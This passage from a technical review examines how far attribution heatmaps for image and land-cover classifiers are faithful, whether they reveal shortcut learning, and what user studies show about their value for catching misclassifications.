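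In some networks, the visible bands contributed most to water pixels even under thick cloud, where they can't show the ground. Lee and Li suspect that these networks learned to associate thick cloud with floods. But a network might instead sensibly use the visible bands to recognise cloud and then give more weight to radar. Replacing the visible bands with their averages would then remove the sign of cloud and change the output, so the visible bands would still get credit. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the network images of thick cloud over dry land and checking whether it classifies the land as water.

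The last two rows of the table differ from the first two because a labelling rule had produced the training labels for flooded land from exactly the bands in the expected set. Lee and Li added the settlement map to the inputs so that the network had everything the rule used. The comparison is therefore partly a synthetic benchmark. For flooded open land, the expected bands determine the training labels, so the alignment of over 99% is evidence that the attributions reflect what the networks learned.

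The evidence is weaker for urban floods. Predicted and true flooded areas overlapped by only 21% to 53%, so the networks may not have learned the rule well. A low alignment could therefore come from either the network or the attribution method. Mamalakis and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring high accuracy.

Lee and Li acknowledge that their method treats the groups as independent and that the alignment score has no firm theoretical basis as an absolute measure. They also score only correctly identified pixels, because it is hard to define the expected explanation of an error. An analyst looking for errors therefore can't use the score directly on misclassified pixels.

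### Maps of volcanoes and sand dunes

Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, made a simpler comparison with human expectations. They trained VGG16, a CNN with several fully connected layers at the end, on images of eight kinds of natural feature, including volcanoes, lakes and craters. It classified 88.05% of the test images correctly. They then counted how many attribution maps met each of several goals:

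| Goal | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights several objects of the same type | 30% | 71% | 79% | 73 |
| Highlights several parts of one object | 31% | 81% | 89% | 214 |
| Captures the object's shape | 76% | 44% | 79% | 826 |
| Highlights the important regions | 81% | 58% | 87% | 826 |
| Stays clear with many high-contrast areas | 86% | 87% | 53% | 207 |
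| Stays clear with low contrast between object and background | 82% | 78% | 50% | 152 |

When an image contains several volcanoes, occlusion misses some of them because the network can still recognise the class from those left uncovered. Grad-CAM maps show shapes poorly because their grid is coarse. In an image of an erupting volcano, Integrated Gradients highlighted the coastline and the gas plume as well as the mouth of the volcano. Experiments on a second dataset with five kinds of feature gave similar results.

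The figures measure plausibility, because Hsu and Li treat a region as important if it contains the feature a person would look for. They have no separate evidence of what the network used. Most of the images were also in the training set, where the network was almost always right. On a wrongly classified image, a good map might have to highlight something other than that feature.

In one image of sand dunes, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients highlighted the dunes, but Grad-CAM highlighted the land around them. Hsu and Li treat this as a failure of Grad-CAM and suggest that discontinuous gradients may be the cause. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients seems at least as likely a cause, because it loses information in some networks, including VGG16.

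Hsu and Li recommend cross-checking results with several methods. Here, the agreement between Occlusion and Integrated Gradients against the third method is weaker evidence than it seems. Occlusion covered parts of the image with a black patch, and Integrated Gradients started from a black image. Both can therefore favour bright areas, and dunes are often brighter than their surroundings. Repeating both with the mean colour as the baseline would show whether they still agree.

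### When expert agreement says something about faithfulness

Mamalakis and colleagues point out that experts judge whether a map makes physical sense by what they already believe about the problem, so they can disagree about the same map. Expert agreement with a map therefore measures how plausible the map is, whether that agreement is judged by a quick look, a localisation score or an alignment score.

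A map's agreement with the known answer becomes evidence of faithfulness when something other than the map shows what the network used. The rule behind the flood labels showed this for open land. A removal test can also show it, as in Glacier Bay, where the detector no longer found the seals once they were masked.

Expert agreement with a map is also stronger evidence that the map is faithful when an unfaithful map would probably have looked different. Suppose an analyst thinks a map is equally likely to be faithful or to merely trace edges. For a village, a faithful map might highlight the houses 90% of the time, and an edge tracing 80% of the time, because houses have many edges. Highlighted houses therefore raise the probability that the map is faithful from 50% to only 53%. For a smooth lake beside that village, a faithful map of "Inland waters" might highlight the open water 90% of the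 time, and an edge tracing just 10%. Highlighted water would raise the probability from 50% to 90%. An analyst who wants expert agreement to be useful evidence should therefore start with tiles where smooth water or pasture lies next to buildings.

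## Using maps to look for shortcuts and wrong classifications

Tiles where smooth pasture lies next to buildings are also a good place to look for shortcuts, such as a network using farm buildings to recognise pasture. Researchers often call a network that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face. An attribution map can suggest that a network relies on a similar cue, but confirming this requires removing the cue and testing the network again.

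### From a suspicion to a test

The search is easiest when the developer starts with a specific guess, which can come from the training labels. Suppose 90% of the "Pastures" tiles contain farm buildings, compared with 30% of the other tiles (all numbers in this procedure are invented). Networks tend to rely on simple cues like these rather than complex ones, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

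The developer then computes maps for many tiles. If buildings cover 3% of the area in 500 pasture tiles but receive 30% of the positive attribution, the maps seem to support the guess. But if an edge detector also puts 25% of its output on buildings, the 30% is weak evidence. Höhl and colleagues warn that simple averages over many maps can be wrong for some methods. Averaging scaled Grad-CAM maps, for example, gives a tile with a very low pasture score as much weight as one with a high score.

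Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) can help sort the maps. It clusters the attribution maps of many images to reveal the strategies a network uses. It should work best for cues that always look alike and stay in one place, such as a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs. Farmyards can lie anywhere in a tile, so their maps may not form a cluster. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and on data in which the cue and the label almost always occurred together.

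The developer can test the guess by adding the cue to tiles that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) developed a score for this test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add the cue to images that lack it and that the network does not assign to the suspected class. The score is the fraction of these images whose prediction switches to that class. They treat a score above 0.85 as proof of a shortcut, and they treat the network as free of the shortcut if the score is below 0.1 for every class.

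For pastures, the developer could paste a farmyard into 200 arable tiles that the network does not label "Pastures". If 150 of them gain the label, the score is 0.75. If only 10 gain it when the developer instead pastes in an equal-sized piece of field, the seam around the patch does not explain the score. The developer could also replace the buildings in real pasture tiles to test whether the network still labels the tiles "Pastures".

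Edited tiles may be out-of-distribution, so the developer should also test the network on real pastures without buildings. Ordinary test accuracy can be high even if the network relies on buildings, because the test tiles usually contain the same link between pasture and buildings as the training tiles. Delzer and Bender point out that exceptions to such links are often too rare to support reliable decisions about a model. If the network recognises 14 of 20 pastures without buildings, its true success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. These pastures may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as steeper land, so the edited tiles are still useful.

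### Errors of "where" and errors of "what"

An attribution map shows where the evidence for a class is, so it can reveal when a network relies on a cue in the wrong place, such as a road, a neighbouring class or a strip of missing data at the tile's border. It does not show how the network interprets that evidence, so it can look normal when the network relies on the right pixels but misinterprets them.

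*Corner Cases* (2025) gives a photographic example of a cue in the wrong place. The researchers placed a small stick insect in the centre of an outdoor scene. One network classified the image as a whiptail lizard and another as a partridge. Grad-CAM highlighted the background, and a check of the training images showed that most images of these two classes had similar surroundings. This check matters because it gives a reason for the error that does not depend on the map.

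Suppose a network classifies a pasture as arable land. The map for "Arable land" highlights the field, as it should if the field were arable. The map for "Pastures" may highlight the same field, because the grass also provides some evidence for the correct class. Subtracting one map from the other shows which pixels favoured arable land, but these also lie in the field. Separate maps for each band can help narrow down the cause of the error. If shortwave infrared favoured arable land, the network may have responded to dry soil between the plants, but the analyst would have to test this by changing the band values.

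Many land-cover errors probably involve cues that attribution maps show poorly. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) notes that these classifications often rely on spectral and texture features spread over several regions, which makes traditional explanation methods less suitable. A cue can also affect the whole tile, leaving no particular location to highlight. For example, if most pasture tiles date from June and most arable tiles from September, a network may learn to tell them apart by season. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) states that attribution methods can also miss a network's sensitivity to geometric transformations, which include rotation.

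| Cause of the wrong label | Likely appearance of a faithful map | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings serve as a shortcut for pasture | Bright buildings, dark grass | Remove or paste in buildings |
| Missing data at the border serves as a shortcut | Bright strip at the border | Fill or crop the strip |
| The network mistakes pasture for arable land | Bright field, as on a correct tile | Change the band values or use another date |
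| The network relies on haze or season | No distinctive location | Compare accuracy across dates |
| The reference label is wrong | Normal map for the true class | Inspect the original image |

### Seals and black ice

In a well-documented environmental case, Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether their seal detector recognised the animals or relied on the ice and rock around them. The detector draws a box around each seal and gives it a confidence score. They used 1,974 drone images of Glacier Bay, including 1,744 for training and 76 for the final test.

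The maps alone did not settle whether the detector relied on the seals, because many of the strongly highlighted pixels lay outside the seal boxes. The share inside was 68% for LayerCAM, 59% for HiResCAM and 49% for LIME. Editing the seals gave clearer evidence. Masking them lowered the detector's confidence by 0.97 on average, and replacing them with noise lowered it by 0.87. Blurring them lowered it by only 0.27, perhaps because a blurred seal keeps its outline.

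The masking experiment shows that the surroundings alone were not enough for the detector to report a seal. Zhou and colleagues edited only the seals and the area right around them, so the surroundings may still have contributed. Pasting seals onto grass or sand would test whether the detector also needs the ice.

They also conclude that colour matters little, because black masks removed 100% of detections. But that figure covers only the 40 of 76 images in which the black mask worked at all. A black mask destroys a seal's shape as well as its colour, so the result cannot show which of the two mattered. Recolouring the seals without changing their shape would be a better test.

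Zhou and colleagues then examined the false detections. These included four dark shapes at the edges of images, one in open water and several patches of black ice. One detection counted as false was a real seal that the annotators had missed. LayerCAM, HiResCAM and LIME all highlighted the black ice itself, and the researchers infer that the detector relied on a superficial resemblance between dark ice and seals.

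That inference is plausible, but the maps do not fully support it. The detector had already drawn a box around the ice, so the maps added little about where the error lay. They could not show whether colour, outline or texture made the ice look like a seal, and the researchers did not edit the ice to find out. Reviewing the false detections without any maps would probably also have revealed that the detector was misclassifying ice.

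The researchers suggest adding more examples of black ice to the training data. Their original selection may have contributed to the problem because it excluded photographs without a seal on floating ice. They did not retrain the detector, so they have not tested whether adding these examples would reduce false detections.

### Corrections with measured gains

It is hard to find a published land-cover study in which researchers discovered a shortcut on attribution maps, corrected it and measured an improvement. The closest environmental example is still Beker and colleagues' volcano detector, which improved after retraining on patterns that had triggered false detections. Najjar (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Machine Learning for Earth Observation*, reports better performance after using attributions to reduce the number of input features and to choose vegetation indices, which are formulas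 that combine several bands. Najjar's aim was to find the inputs a model needs, which differs from finding shortcuts because an input can be unnecessary without being a shortcut.

Studies of photographs report larger gains, though often without using attribution maps. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used object masks from a segmentation model to remove misleading backgrounds, and accuracy reached 100% on one set of car images. The approach does not transfer easily to land-cover tiles, which have no background to remove.

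*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (2024) applies Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to wrongly classified images and treats the most highlighted regions as shortcuts. This makes sense when the network relies on a cue outside the area it is meant to classify. But when a network mistakes pasture for arable land, the method would mark the field itself as the shortcut, and discouraging the network from using the field would make its classifications worse.

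Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network when training data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. Three use explanation methods and two, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting, do not. The three that use explanations generally did better, and one of them, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, improved performance on new data most consistently. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's prediction and adds them to the training data. For example, an altered image of a pasture might have no farm buildings but keep the label "Pastures".

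This result is weaker support for heatmaps than it may seem. The most consistent of the three explanation-based methods uses altered images, and the other two use a direction in the network's activations that represents the cue. The researchers used heatmaps mainly through SpRAy, to sort images into groups with and without the shortcut. Four of the five methods need such groups, but the researchers often had trouble finding them with SpRAy.

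### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Shortcuts are much harder to find when the developer has no particular guess about what they are. Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then used the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation to compare networks that relied on the cue with clean networks.

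They used SSIM to measure how similar the maps were, the same index of brightness and pattern used in the randomisation tests. As a rule of thumb, they called 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. An "ideal" map highlights only the planted cue.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
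|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in image: network that uses it and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag in image: clean network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur in image: network that uses it and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| No tag in image: network that uses tags and clean network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps could reveal a visible tag when the image contained one. The blur was much harder to detect. In a satellite image, haze or a change in processing resembles the blur more than the tag, because it has no sharp outline and may cover the whole tile.

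False alarms were also a serious problem. A clean network's map resembled the ideal map for the tag nearly as closely as the map of a network that really used the tag. For dog photographs, the clean network's plain gradient map was even the closer match, with a similarity score of 0.76 against 0.71. An auditor who concluded from a bright tag that the network relied on it could easily be wrong. For the same reason, if a map highlights farm buildings, the image should be edited to test whether the network relies on them before anyone retrains it.

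The last row represents an auditor who sees only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps fail to reveal the shortcut in this case. The two maps are very similar for guided backpropagation, but the other three methods score below 0.4, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so those maps do differ. However, maps from two clean networks might differ just as much, and the figures are hard to interpret without that comparison. The researchers' experiment with 200 participants also cast doubt on the maps' practical value.

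*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) criticises these measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored between 0.965 and 0.996 on three of the similarity measures, and a perfect heatmap scored between 0.990 and 1.000. Because the scores are so close, these three measures cannot show how informative a heatmap is.

They propose a different test, in which a separate classifier receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a network that relied on a planted cue or from a clean one. For each cue, they trained 100 networks of each kind, using 70 of each to train the classifier and the other 30 to test it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on simple drawn shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on computer-generated 3D scenes.

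In the 3D scenes, accuracy was at least 0.98 even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. The maps of these images showed no sign of the shortcut that would be obvious to a person. Maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut that an auditor cannot see.

The result does not give an auditor a practical way to find unknown shortcuts. The classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same planted cue, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody gave the classifier a description of it. An auditor with one land-cover network and no guess about the shortcut has no such examples. A better start is to divide the labelled test tiles by country, season and processing version and compare the error rates. Attribution maps for the group with the highest error rate may then suggest a specific cue to test.

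### Odd maps and low confidence

An analyst may also want to find individual wrong labels without searching for a common cause. In an invented example, a network mislabels 100 of 1,000 tiles. The analyst looks at every map and flags the tiles whose maps look odd. These include 60 of the mislabeled tiles but also 180 correct ones, so only a quarter of the flagged tiles are errors. The other 40 mislabeled tiles have normal-looking maps, perhaps because the network used the right field but misclassified it.

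Checking 240 random tiles would find 24 errors on average, so the odd maps clearly help. But the analyst could also check the 240 tiles with the lowest confidence, meaning the lowest probability for the predicted class. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a group of tiles with an average confidence of 70% contains about 30% errors. Suppose this holds for the 240 least confident tiles, so that they contain 72 errors, and that 110 tiles, including 50 errors, are on both lists:

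| Tiles checked | Number of tiles | Errors found | Share of checked tiles that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| Odd maps | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| Lowest confidence | 240 | 72 | 30% |
| Both lists combined | 370 | 82 | 22% |

Odd maps would be the better choice if the least confident tiles contained fewer than 60 errors, which could happen with a badly calibrated network. Confidence would still be quicker to use, because the network provides it with every prediction, whereas the analyst has to look at all 1,000 maps to find the odd ones. At ten seconds per map, this takes nearly three hours, not including the time to check labels.

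The maps may be more useful when used alongside the network's confidence. A network that relies on farm buildings can label a tile as pasture with high confidence because the buildings are easy to see. If that label is wrong, the tile will not appear among the least confident ones, but its map may look odd. In the example, 130 tiles have odd maps and high confidence, and only 10 of them (8%) are wrong. But if all 10 errors come from the same shortcut, finding them could lead to a correction that prevents many more.

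### Relevance maps sorted by uncertainty

In *Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)*, Emam and Roscher (2025) combined relevance maps with a measure of uncertainty. They used only the three visible bands of the Fennoscandian naturalness tiles from Stomberg and colleagues. Their network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and weighs the relations between them, so the results may not apply to a CNN.

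Their uncertainty measure does not use the class probability. The network summarises each tile as a vector z, and the method calculates how far z lies from the average vector μ_c of each class c in the training data:

uncertainty = the smallest value over all classes of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

The matrix Σ describes how much the vectors vary around their class averages, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the training tiles vary a lot. Suppose there is only one feature, the class averages are 2 and 5, and the standard deviation is 0.5. A tile at 3 is two standard deviations from the first class and four from the second, so its uncertainty is 2. The most uncertain tiles often showed clouds, bare rock or open water.

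This measure detects unfamiliar tiles rather than wrong labels. A tile with familiar farm buildings could lie close to the average for "Pastures" and get a low uncertainty even if the land around the buildings is arable. Both this measure and the class probability can therefore miss shortcut errors.

Emam and Roscher sorted the tiles by uncertainty, averaged the relevance for each CORINE land-cover class and compared the results with the Human Influence Index, an established measure of human impact. They presumably reversed the index, since it rises with human impact. The correlation was 0.60 for all tiles, 0.85 for the most certain half and 0.91 for the most certain 30%. Relevance was more evenly spread over the land-cover classes when they included less certain tiles.

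They take this as evidence that explanations become less clear as uncertainty increases. But sorting by uncertainty also changes which landscapes are in the sample. If the uncertain tiles contain more rock and water, relevance will spread to those classes even when every map is faithful. In addition, agreement with the index measures plausibility. Comparing certain and uncertain tiles with the same mix of land covers would give a clearer answer.

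The study does not test whether odd maps identify wrong predictions, and its data would make this difficult. The network was 99% accurate, so it misclassified only around 24 of the roughly 2,390 test tiles.

An analyst can run the missing test on a labelled sample. Someone who doesn't know which predictions are wrong first marks the odd maps, and the analyst then compares error rates between tiles with odd maps and tiles with ordinary ones at similar confidence. In the triage example, the error rate among the 760 more confident tiles is 8% for odd maps (10 of 130) and 3% for ordinary ones (18 of 630). With so few errors, even that difference is barely distinguishable from chance, so the test needs a large sample or a network that makes more mistakes.

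## Whether maps help people catch wrong classifications

Even if odd-looking maps appear more often on mislabelled tiles, they may help little, because the person checking the labels has to notice that a map is odd and draw the right conclusion from it. Only an experiment with people can show whether checkers do both.

### What a fair test compares

In such an experiment, people judge whether a network's labels are right, some of them with a map and some without. Both groups should see the network's confidence, because an analyst has that anyway. The researchers then have to score decisions on correct and wrong labels separately, since a map can raise overall accuracy while people catch fewer errors. In this invented case, a network labels 100 tiles and gets 10 of them wrong:

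| | Label and confidence | Label, confidence and map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people accept | 95% | 99% |
| Wrong labels that people reject | 40% (4 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| Right decisions overall | 89.5% | 91.1% |

People with the map make more right decisions because they accept almost everything, but they catch half as many errors. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates people's readiness to accept a label from their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones:

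d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of correct labels rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here d′ is 1.39 without the map and 1.48 with it. The two groups were about equally good at telling right classifications from wrong ones, and the map mainly made people less critical.

Asking people how much they trust the network can't replace these counts. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) cites earlier studies in which heatmaps often raised people's stated trust in the network without improving their performance when using it.

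### A review of 68 studies

Müller's review covers only how heatmaps affected people's performance, not their stated trust. She found 68 studies, nearly all experiments, in 52 publications. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared performance with and without heatmaps. They found a benefit on some measure or in some condition in 26 of these (55.3%), no effect in 33 (70.2%) and worse performance in 14 (29.8%). The counts add up to more than 47 because many studies had mixed results.

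Müller warns against reading much into these percentages, which record only that an outcome occurred, not its size. She also included studies regardless of quality, and just over half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Still, the counts show that nobody can assume a benefit.

Whether maps helped depended more on the task than on the attribution method. They helped most consistently when people checked whether a network relied on a bias. Müller found no convincing evidence that they helped people classify the image itself, whether the classes were easy or hard. This fits the limitation that a map shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. Looking for a shortcut in a land-cover network resembles the first task, and deciding whether a tile is really pasture resembles the second, although Müller concedes that the two tasks are not sharply distinct.

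The effect also depended on whether the network was right. In studies about understanding the network, maps mostly helped when its answer was wrong, but in studies about classifying images, they helped only when its answer was right. In one medical study, for example, maps made physicians more accurate when a disease was present, but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. An analyst who checks single labels needs help catching wrong answers, and the maps in the classification studies didn't provide it.

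Another study found that attribution maps made people agree more with a network's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones. An analyst who reacted this way would lose part of the benefit of checking the tiles with the least confident predictions first.

In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, maps helped people judge networks with some kinds of fault but not others. They gave people a more realistic view of networks that relied on a misleading cue, though participants still did not fully reject these networks. The maps did not help when the fault lay in wrong training labels, reset weights or out-of-distribution inputs.

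Fourteen of the studies compared people's performance with automated scores for the maps, and the two typically did not match, whether the scores measured faithfulness or overlap with the areas people consider important. Deliberately distorting the maps often made little difference to performance, and in one study well-placed maps led people to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong. If an analyst can already see that a tile contains grass, a map that highlights the grass adds nothing, however faithful it is. A good score in a removal or localisation test is therefore weak evidence that a map will help anyone.

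### Predicting what a network will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether maps help people learn how a network behaves. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a CNN would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's answers: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms.

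Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about. People with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, and people without them 55.1%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Showing the network's class scores had no significant effect.

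Neither group did well. The network predicted the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

It is less clear whether the maps helped with the network's mistakes in particular. Participants as a whole correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the mistakes, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These come right after the overall accuracy of participants with maps, so they may describe only that group. If they do, people without maps must have scored about 45% on false alarms and 30% on misses, and nearly all of the benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong. This would fit the pattern in the review. However,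 Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support conclusions about each type of outcome separately, partly because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs.

The maps changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features could be located on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't, who mentioned background and colour more often. This shift could be a disadvantage for an analyst whose network relies on haze or season, because the map would draw attention to particular fields and away from the tile as a whole.

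Müller reports that Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which participants predicted a network's answers. The instructions were essentially the same each time, but what participants had to learn varied. Maps helped when the network relied on a bias and when participants had to learn how it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help when the network often confused two similar fox species and participants had to predict which one it would choose. A network that confuses "Pastures" with "Natural grassland and sparsely vegetated areas" presents much the same problem.

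### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested a task closer to the analyst's. They showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half of the participants judged images from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object, and the rest judged images of 120 dog breeds. After some training, each participant made 30 decisions that counted toward the results.

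The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. Each participant belonged to one of five groups:

| Shown besides label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
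| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. On the dog images, participants who saw its maps did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. Grad-CAM made no detectable difference on either the ImageNet or the dog images. With about 32 people per group and the published spread of scores, the 95% interval for its effect runs from roughly −4 to +4 percentage points on ImageNet and from −6 to +4 on dogs, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

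The heatmap of the most conspicuous object did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets. A separate program computed that heatmap without using the classifier, so it is a useful control, like an edge detector in a removal test, for how well a map can do with no information about the model.

The results favor maps more when the mix of photographs is more natural. Nguyen and colleagues removed the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match the full collection, where most labels are correct. On ImageNet, accepting labels by a confidence threshold alone gave 80.79% accuracy. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.79%, and people who saw heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. On dogs, people did worse than the threshold's 81.14% both with heatmaps and without any explanation. Only the group shown similar training images did better, at 82.88%.

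Participants with explanations tended to accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right. As in the invented example, this may explain part of the gain on ImageNet. It can't explain all of it, because the group with the heatmap of conspicuous objects rejected more labels than the others and still did better than the group without a heatmap.

On the adversarial dog photographs, showing people either heatmaps or similar images tended to make them accept wrong labels. The heatmaps often marked a broad region of the dog's body without identifying a feature that distinguishes its breed. A Grad-CAM map that highlights a whole field likewise doesn't show what distinguishes one kind of grassland from another.

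Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether localisation scores, which measure how much a map overlaps the labelled object, predict the accuracy of people who see the map. They correlated three such scores with people's accuracy on correctly classified photographs. The highest correlation was 0.22, so that score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

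A small extra experiment with machine-learning researchers gave a similar ranking. Six experts who were shown similar training images were right 76.67% of the time, and five who were shown Grad-CAM maps were right 68.00% of the time. None of the experts worked without an explanation, so the result does not show whether the maps helped or harmed them.

### Telling the right map from the wrong ones

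A person who knows the subject may ignore the map and judge the label directly. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *HIVE* by hiding the class names. Across experiments with nearly 1,000 participants in total, they tested Grad-CAM and three methods that build the explanation into the network itself. They tested all four methods on photographs of birds and two of them, including Grad-CAM, on ImageNet as well.

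In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If people either recognised the correct prediction or guessed, they recognised it in (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 20% of cases.

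These headline figures cover several methods, not just Grad-CAM. Guessing is also an easy standard to beat, as Müller points out, because the explanations were the only thing that distinguished the four options. The explanations contained some information about which prediction was right, but not enough for people to rely on.

Participants still liked the explanations. They wanted a network without explanations to be between 6.2% and 10.9% more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations. Analysts surveyed about their preferences could therefore favour a heatmap that doesn't improve their accuracy.

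### Building damage seen from above

In the closest experiment with satellite images, Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) asked 60 crowdworkers to grade building damage from pairs of images taken before and after hurricanes, floods, wildfires and an earthquake (*Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*). The crowdworkers graded the damage as none, minor, major or destroyed, and explained their grades with marks on the image and written notes. The researchers then showed some of these explanations to 60 other crowdworkers as the output of an AI system. The experiment does not test gradient maps, because people made all the explanations.

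The second group judged each pair of images five times. They first saw only the images, then, one at a time, the supposed AI's grade, its marks on the image, its notes on those marks and its overall explanation. Each participant judged four pairs, and the AI's grade was wrong for one pair.

Morrison and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation, with 15 people for each kind in each situation. One kind was causal reasoning, for example that a building must be damaged because a flood surrounds it. The other three were comparisons of the images before and after the disaster, descriptions of how much of the building was damaged, and counts of the damaged buildings nearby.

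Participants relied too much on the AI's grade when it was wrong. With the three non-causal kinds of explanation, accuracy fell as participants gave up correct grades to agree with the AI. One participant had correctly seen minor damage, read that the AI's grade was "destroyed", and "looked even harder for a destroyed building". Causal explanations misled participants less. Between seeing the wrong grade and seeing the full explanation, participants' accuracy changed more favourably with causal explanations than with any other kind (p between 0.001 and 0.035).

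The advantage of causal explanations is less certain than these p-values suggest, because each kind of explanation was shown with a different pair of images. The pair for causal explanations included a wildfire scene that was among the two easiest for the first group of crowdworkers, while the pair for explanations about the extent of damage included a flood scene that was among the two hardest. Measuring changes in accuracy does not fully remove this problem, since people may recover more easily from bad advice about an easy image. When the researchers compared the final judgements with the first ones, made before any AI output, the change in accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation (p = 0.67).

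In the causal group, accuracy on the wrongly graded images rose steeply when the written notes appeared, not when the marks did. When the grade was right but the marks were in the wrong place, the marks alone drew many people in this group away from the damaged building. A heatmap resembles the marks without the notes, so it may mislead people without giving them an argument they can check. This is only a hypothesis, since each group had 15 people.

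### From dogs and foxes to pastures

None of these experiments showed an analyst a gradient map of a land-cover tile. The expert material in Müller's review was medical images in six studies, sonar images in one and chess positions in another. The remote-sensing review by Höhl and colleagues included only one study with users, which concerned crop models. Their search ended in October 2023 and Müller's in February 2024, so neither review covers newer experiments. Without direct tests on analysts, it is unclear how far results from photographs apply to them.

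Land-cover analysts differ from lay people most obviously in expertise. An analyst who has seen thousands of fields from above has more reason to overrule the network than a lay person who can't tell two dog breeds apart. But in other fields, maps have not usually helped experts. Medical experts mostly did no better with maps than without them, and maps did not make experts more accurate at finding mines in sonar images. One study found that experienced radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones. This suggests that Grad-CAM, which has only 16 cells on a Sentinel-2 tile, may help analysts less than a more detailed map would.

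Land cover also lacks the clear outlines of objects such as dogs and horses, and *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, gives some reason to think that Grad-CAM suits such images. Participants classified photographs in which only the most highlighted areas were visible. The areas Grad-CAM selected were easy to interpret for landscapes and indoor scenes but not for objects. The pattern was reversed for XRAI, a method that highlights connected regions.

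Those landscapes were ordinary photographs, and the experiment shows only that the highlighted area is often enough to name the scene. But an analyst has to decide whether a label is wrong, and recognising a patch as grass doesn't help them decide between "Pastures" and "Natural grassland and sparsely vegetated areas".

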